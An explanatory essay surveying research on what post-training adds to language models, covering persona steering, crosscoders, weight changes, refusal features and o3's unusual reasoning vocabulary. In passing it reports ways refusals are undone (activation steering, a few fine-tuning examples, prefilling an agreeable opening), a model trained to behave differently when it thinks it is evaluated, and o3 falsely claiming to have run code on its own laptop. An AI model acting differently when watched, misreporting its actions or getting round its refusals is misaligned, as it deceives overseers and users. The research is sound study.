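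The toxic vectors were almost unchanged after DPO. Training had made small adjustments throughout the network, which together shifted its activations away from the region that triggers those vectors. When the researchers enlarged the weights that trigger just seven of them, toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. They suspect that the KL penalty encourages DPO to bypass the vectors because it rewards leaving most of the model as it was. The result concerns offensive vocabulary in an old model rather than a persona with goals, and the researchers had to edit the weights to restore the behavior.

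*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a case closer to a suppressed character. When a prompt asked a post-trained model to play an evil persona, the model complied with none of the most harmful requests, and in one example it refused the role itself. Adding a certain direction to its activations raised compliance to 95% and made the model speak in the evil persona's voice. On questions about itself, where there was nothing to refuse, its evilness rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the ordinary Assistant prompt, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, however strongly the direction was added. The direction therefore seems to amplify whichever persona the prompt has set up, and the evil one must have been available to amplify.

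However, compliance also rose to 45% under the Assistant prompt, without any visible evil. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* attributes the change in compliance to the shift in persona, but the Assistant result suggests that the steering also weakens refusals directly.

The shift also works in the other direction. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play an embittered cyberbully, and it described how it would torment people from anonymous accounts. When they steered it towards the Assistant, it gave a detached account of why successful people can be annoying online. This was a separate reply to the same prompt, so it doesn't test Nardo's conjecture that the good character is gone once the bad one has spoken.

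### Further training and filtered text

A little more training can also undo alignment. Lee and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 that did so with as few as 100 examples. That few could revive even a persona that alignment training had made extremely rare, because 100 examples that each tripled its odds would multiply them by about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Fast relapse therefore doesn't show that the old behavior had remained likely. It would be better evidence that the persona survived if a model that had never learned the behavior took much longer to acquire it from the same examples.

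More recent work on emergent misalignment shows that a suppressed behavior can return even when the new training examples don't display it. But those experiments typically used thousands of examples, so they provide little evidence about how few are needed.

Removing harmful text before pretraining might prevent harmful behavior more thoroughly than suppressing it later. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove that a model that fits its pretraining text well will reproduce harmful content found there. They show that the model's error on harmful subjects is at most its overall error divided by the share of prompts about those subjects. With an overall error of 1% and a share of 5%, the limit is 20%, so the model must imitate the harmful text fairly well. If filtering cut the share to 0.5%, the limit would be 200%, which is no constraint, so the proof doesn't rule out that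 filtering works. They also prove that users can always get around alignment training, but they assume that harmful behavior survives the training, so this result is not evidence that it does.

In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most text about AI divided the base model's odds of a misaligned choice by about 1.8. In the calculation above, a single message with a ratio of 3 would more than reverse that. Adding stories about well-behaved AI divided the odds by about 8, which two such messages would slightly more than reverse. The comparison is rough, because an average over test questions isn't the weight of a persona. Nardo's argument from simplicity also suggests that filtering will have limited gains, since a model that has learned in detail what a good assistant does may need very little more information to represent the opposite kind of assistant.

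## What does post-training add to the base model?

When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after post-training, researchers can compare the two networks as well as the text they generate. A component of the post-trained model with no counterpart in the base model may be something post-training added.

### Features in two networks

At each token, a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, produces 2,304 activations. The network stores more concepts than that, so it represents each one as a direction across many activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of these directions, called features, and rebuilds the activations by adding up a few features. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature to decide what to name it.

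Dictionaries learned from base models usually still work after post-training, and *The persona selection model* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one example. But a dictionary can fit well on average and still miss a rare feature that post-training added. If the new feature is active on one token in 10,000, a dictionary that lacks it loses almost no accuracy overall.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both the base model and the chat model. Each feature has a single strength for a given piece of text but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the base model shrinks to zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

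In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard method identified 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them were not actually chat-only. The method penalizes the length of each direction, which causes two kinds of error. When a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero even though the concept is there. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, because this leaves the total penalty unchanged.

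To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each supposedly chat-only feature appeared in the base model's activations, as a fraction of its strength in the chat model. The ratio was above 0.6 for 67% of them. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that limits how many features can be active instead of penalizing their length. It had 134 chat-only features, or 0.2% of its dictionary, and only one failed the same check.

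| Models compared | Tuned-only features, standard method | Share that were false | Tuned-only features, corrected method | Features with a ratio below 0.4, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | 55 |
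| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ProRL | 59 | 98% | 0 | 2 |

The count depends on the cutoff, as the last column shows, but even the looser cutoff includes little more than 1% of Gemma's features. Most features have directions of similar length in both models. Sometimes training seems to have changed when the network uses a concept but not how it represents that concept. The standard crosscoder produced 109 pairs of features, each with one chat-only and one base-only feature that pointed in almost the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts.

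The last row is the most relevant to reward training, although ProRL's starting model was not a base model. ProRL had become much better at graph-coloring puzzles, yet the corrected crosscoder found no feature specific to the trained model. Training may have combined existing features in new ways. The crosscoder could also have missed a new feature, because the activations came from ordinary chats and mathematical reasoning, where a graph-coloring feature might never be active.

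### What the feature counts leave out

To measure how much the features matter, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of the features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features did, so any count of features leaves out much of what chat training changed.

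The method also favors shared features. The crosscoder will learn a feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model rather than one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When the researchers removed this bias, they found more chat-only features, but the extra ones were more often shared concepts that the crosscoder had split in two. The bias therefore probably doesn't hide many new features in this case.

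*The persona selection model* warns of a bias towards reused features that people can interpret, and this bias is harder to correct. People recognize a feature for sarcasm because they have read sarcastic text, but they might dismiss as noise a feature that serves a purpose no human writer ever had.

Even the 134 chat-only features may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing concept that now activates on different text.

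### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published weights from before and after each stage of training. Reward and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. One of the comparisons starts from a true base model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reward training directly to its V3 base model, and 86% of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 steps. (V3 has 671 billion weights, so about 94 billion still changed.)

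The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and let only those weights change, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training. The sets of weights changed in runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Reward training appears to leave most of the base model's weights unchanged partly because of rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that training produces updates for nearly all the weights, but rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. If each step moves the weight by 0.000003, it takes about 26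 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes. The paper also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the pattern of unchanged weights disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reward training does change some weights more than others, and that rounding only makes this pattern easier to see. In its experiments, reward training changed the weights that matter most to the pretrained network's structure less often than chance would predict. Both accounts can be right, since rounding can hide small changes throughout the network even if training changes some weights more than others.

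The share of weights that training changes may depend less on the type of training than on whether the training text resembles the model's own. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. Preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference, as 69.8% of weights stayed the same in a run with the penalty and 68.8% in a run without it.

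*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as reward training continues. It also finds that reward training changes the weights of different models in largely unrelated directions, while supervised training changes them in more similar directions. This is compatible with the overlap in changed weights between random seeds, because two runs can change the same weights in different directions.

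### Small changes with large effects

The share of weights that change is a poor measure of how much behavior changes. Suppose a unit in the network adds up 4,000 inputs, each of size 1, with weights of 0.02 that are positive or negative at random. The total is typically about 1.3 in size. If training changes 14% of those weights by a tenth (0.002 each), always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 1.1. A total of 1.3 would nearly double, and a total of -1.3 would almost disappear. This happened in the experiment on toxic language in GPT-2, where small adjustments throughout the network bypassed vectors that had barely changed.

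Many weights can also change without affecting a network's outputs, as happens when we swap two units in a layer along with all their connections. The dense weight changes from supervised fine-tuning therefore don't prove that it adds more than reward training does.

### Which tokens change

In 2023, Lin and colleagues gave chat models and their base models the same text and compared their predictions for each token. The two usually ranked the same next token highest, and most differences involved style, such as transitional phrases and safety disclaimers. The researchers also got good assistant behavior from base models with as few as three examples in the prompt, and concluded that alignment training might be largely superficial.

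Later studies found that the differences are concentrated at the start of a response. In the Gemma comparison, the chat model's predictions diverged from those made from base-model activations more than three times as much over the early tokens as over full responses. Wei and colleagues measured the same pattern after reward training alone. On competition mathematics, the base and trained models differed 10 to 107 times as much at the first token as in the middle of a response.

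Counting matching tokens makes the base and post-trained models look more alike than they are, because the base model predicts each token from the response so far. Once a response has begun with an apology and a refusal, a base model can easily continue it. If the two models' predictions differ only on the first token of a 200-token refusal, they match on 99.5% of tokens, even though the base model on its own might have given the user the forbidden instructions.

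The opening of a response also affects whether a model finds a correct solution. Wei and colleagues took two models trained on formatting instructions and made them open their responses as the base model would. Both then solved more mathematics problems within 32 attempts. When the base models were given the trained models' openings, Qwen3-8B solved fewer problems within 32 attempts, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not, so the opening explains only part of the change.

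### Consistent refusal

Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that base models refuse some harmful requests even without post-training, although most writers on the internet are not AI systems turning people down. A prompt with a few sample refusals can make these models refuse more often.

Post-training changes the model's reliability most, and reweighting can explain that. A base model that refuses each harmful request half the time will almost never refuse 20 in a row. An exact tilt at β = 0.1 raises the probability of each refusal to 99.995%, so the model refuses all 20 about 99.9% of the time. But refusing a new kind of dangerous request depends on weights shared across requests, which the formula doesn't cover.

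Several of the chat-only features in Gemma respond to different reasons for refusing. One is active when a user expresses dislike of French people but not when a user asks how to build a bomb, and another responds to requests for harmful instructions. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the second feature while the model processed a question about making cheese, the model replied that it could not provide instructions because cheesemaking requires safety precautions, then gave general information about the process. Strengthening the first feature made the model object to stereotypes before it discussed cheese.

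These features clearly influence refusal, and the ability to sort requests this finely may be something post-training adds. But we can't attribute it to reward training, because chat models usually learn from written examples of refusals as well, and a comparison of the base model with the finished one includes both kinds of training. The refusals are also sometimes easy to undo. *The persona selection model* notes that if someone begins the model's answer with a cheerful agreement to help, the model will often go on to help, as a text predictor would.

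### Knowing which model it is

A base model can write as an AI assistant because its training text describes many of them. But it can't reliably give the name, developer or release date of a product newer than that text, so those facts have to come from another source.

Reward alone is a very poor way to teach a model arbitrary facts. If a developer chose a ten-letter name at random from the roughly 140 trillion possibilities and rewarded the model only for giving that name, the model would almost certainly never give it during training. One sentence in a prompt or a training document would supply the name at once.

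Supervised text can also teach a model how it is supposed to behave. *The persona selection model* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama Nemotron on documents describing it as a model that adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. The training text gave the model a new fact about itself, and the model acted on it using a coding skill it already had.

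One chat-only feature in Gemma responds to questions about personal experiences and emotions. Its activation peaked at 57 when a user asked when the model had been scared, but at 16 when the user asked when people are scared. The chat model therefore treats questions about itself differently from similar questions about people, although post-training may have repurposed an older feature to do this.

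Post-training has taught these models that they are AI systems, but it has not removed all the human details from their character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained human sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. *The persona selection model* attributes such mistakes to the human characters in pretraining text.

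### The vocabulary in o3's reasoning

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that o3's written reasoning used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" in places where their ordinary meanings made little sense. Developers rarely write demonstrations in this style, so it is more likely than refusal to have come from reward training.

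A base model can write any of these words, so sampling would eventually produce similar passages, but this doesn't explain why they became common. At the exact optimum, odd wording could spread only if it helped the model succeed or tended to accompany reasoning that did. In practice, training can also spread useless habits, because policy gradients more strongly reinforce whichever successful wording is already more common, and because a habit learned on one problem can spread to others through shared weights.

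A strong KL penalty would discourage such a change. Suppose the base model uses one of these words in an odd sense once in 100,000 words, and the trained model does so once in 200. That habit adds at least 0.026 nats per word to the KL divergence if the base model keeps reverting to normal usage, or about 130 nats over 5,000 words of reasoning. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be about 5, far more than a reward between 0 and 1 could offset. With no KL penalty, nothing would be subtracted from the reward for this habit. OpenAI has not published the settings it used for o3, so we can't tell which case applies.

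Researchers could test whether o3's words have private meanings by replacing them with plain definitions. If accuracy falls whatever definitions they try, the words may serve a purpose that ordinary English does not. But o3 could also have learned the style from supervised examples that an earlier model wrote. Ruling this out would require o3's base model, its supervised examples and several checkpoints from reward training, none of which OpenAI has released.

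The persona view gives little guidance on whether a model's reasoning will stay readable. According to *The persona selection model*, reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's own thoughts, but there is no such reason for it to resemble human thought if the network treats it as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's answer.

### Demonstrations and rewards

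Supervised examples can add much more information than rewards can. If a model's average surprisal on a 300-token demonstration is 2 bits per token, the demonstration contains 600 bits of information that the model did not predict, while a right-or-wrong check provides at most one bit.

On-policy distillation falls between training on new text and training on a reward. A student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for every token. The student sees no new text, but it gets far more information than a single score would provide. Wei and colleagues used a teacher that had learned to follow formatting instructions, and the student's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 34% to 9%. The answers the student came to favor were generally not the ones the teacher favored most, so the student had not simply copied the teacher's preferences.

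Later reward training can also erase what demonstrations added. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 correct mathematics solutions, which in some versions began with a step-by-step derivation. They then rewarded the models for following formatting instructions. The gentlest fine-tuning retained its effect longest, and after 70 steps of reward training that model began only 3% of its responses to competition problems with a bare answer. By step 100, every model began all its responses to these problems that way.
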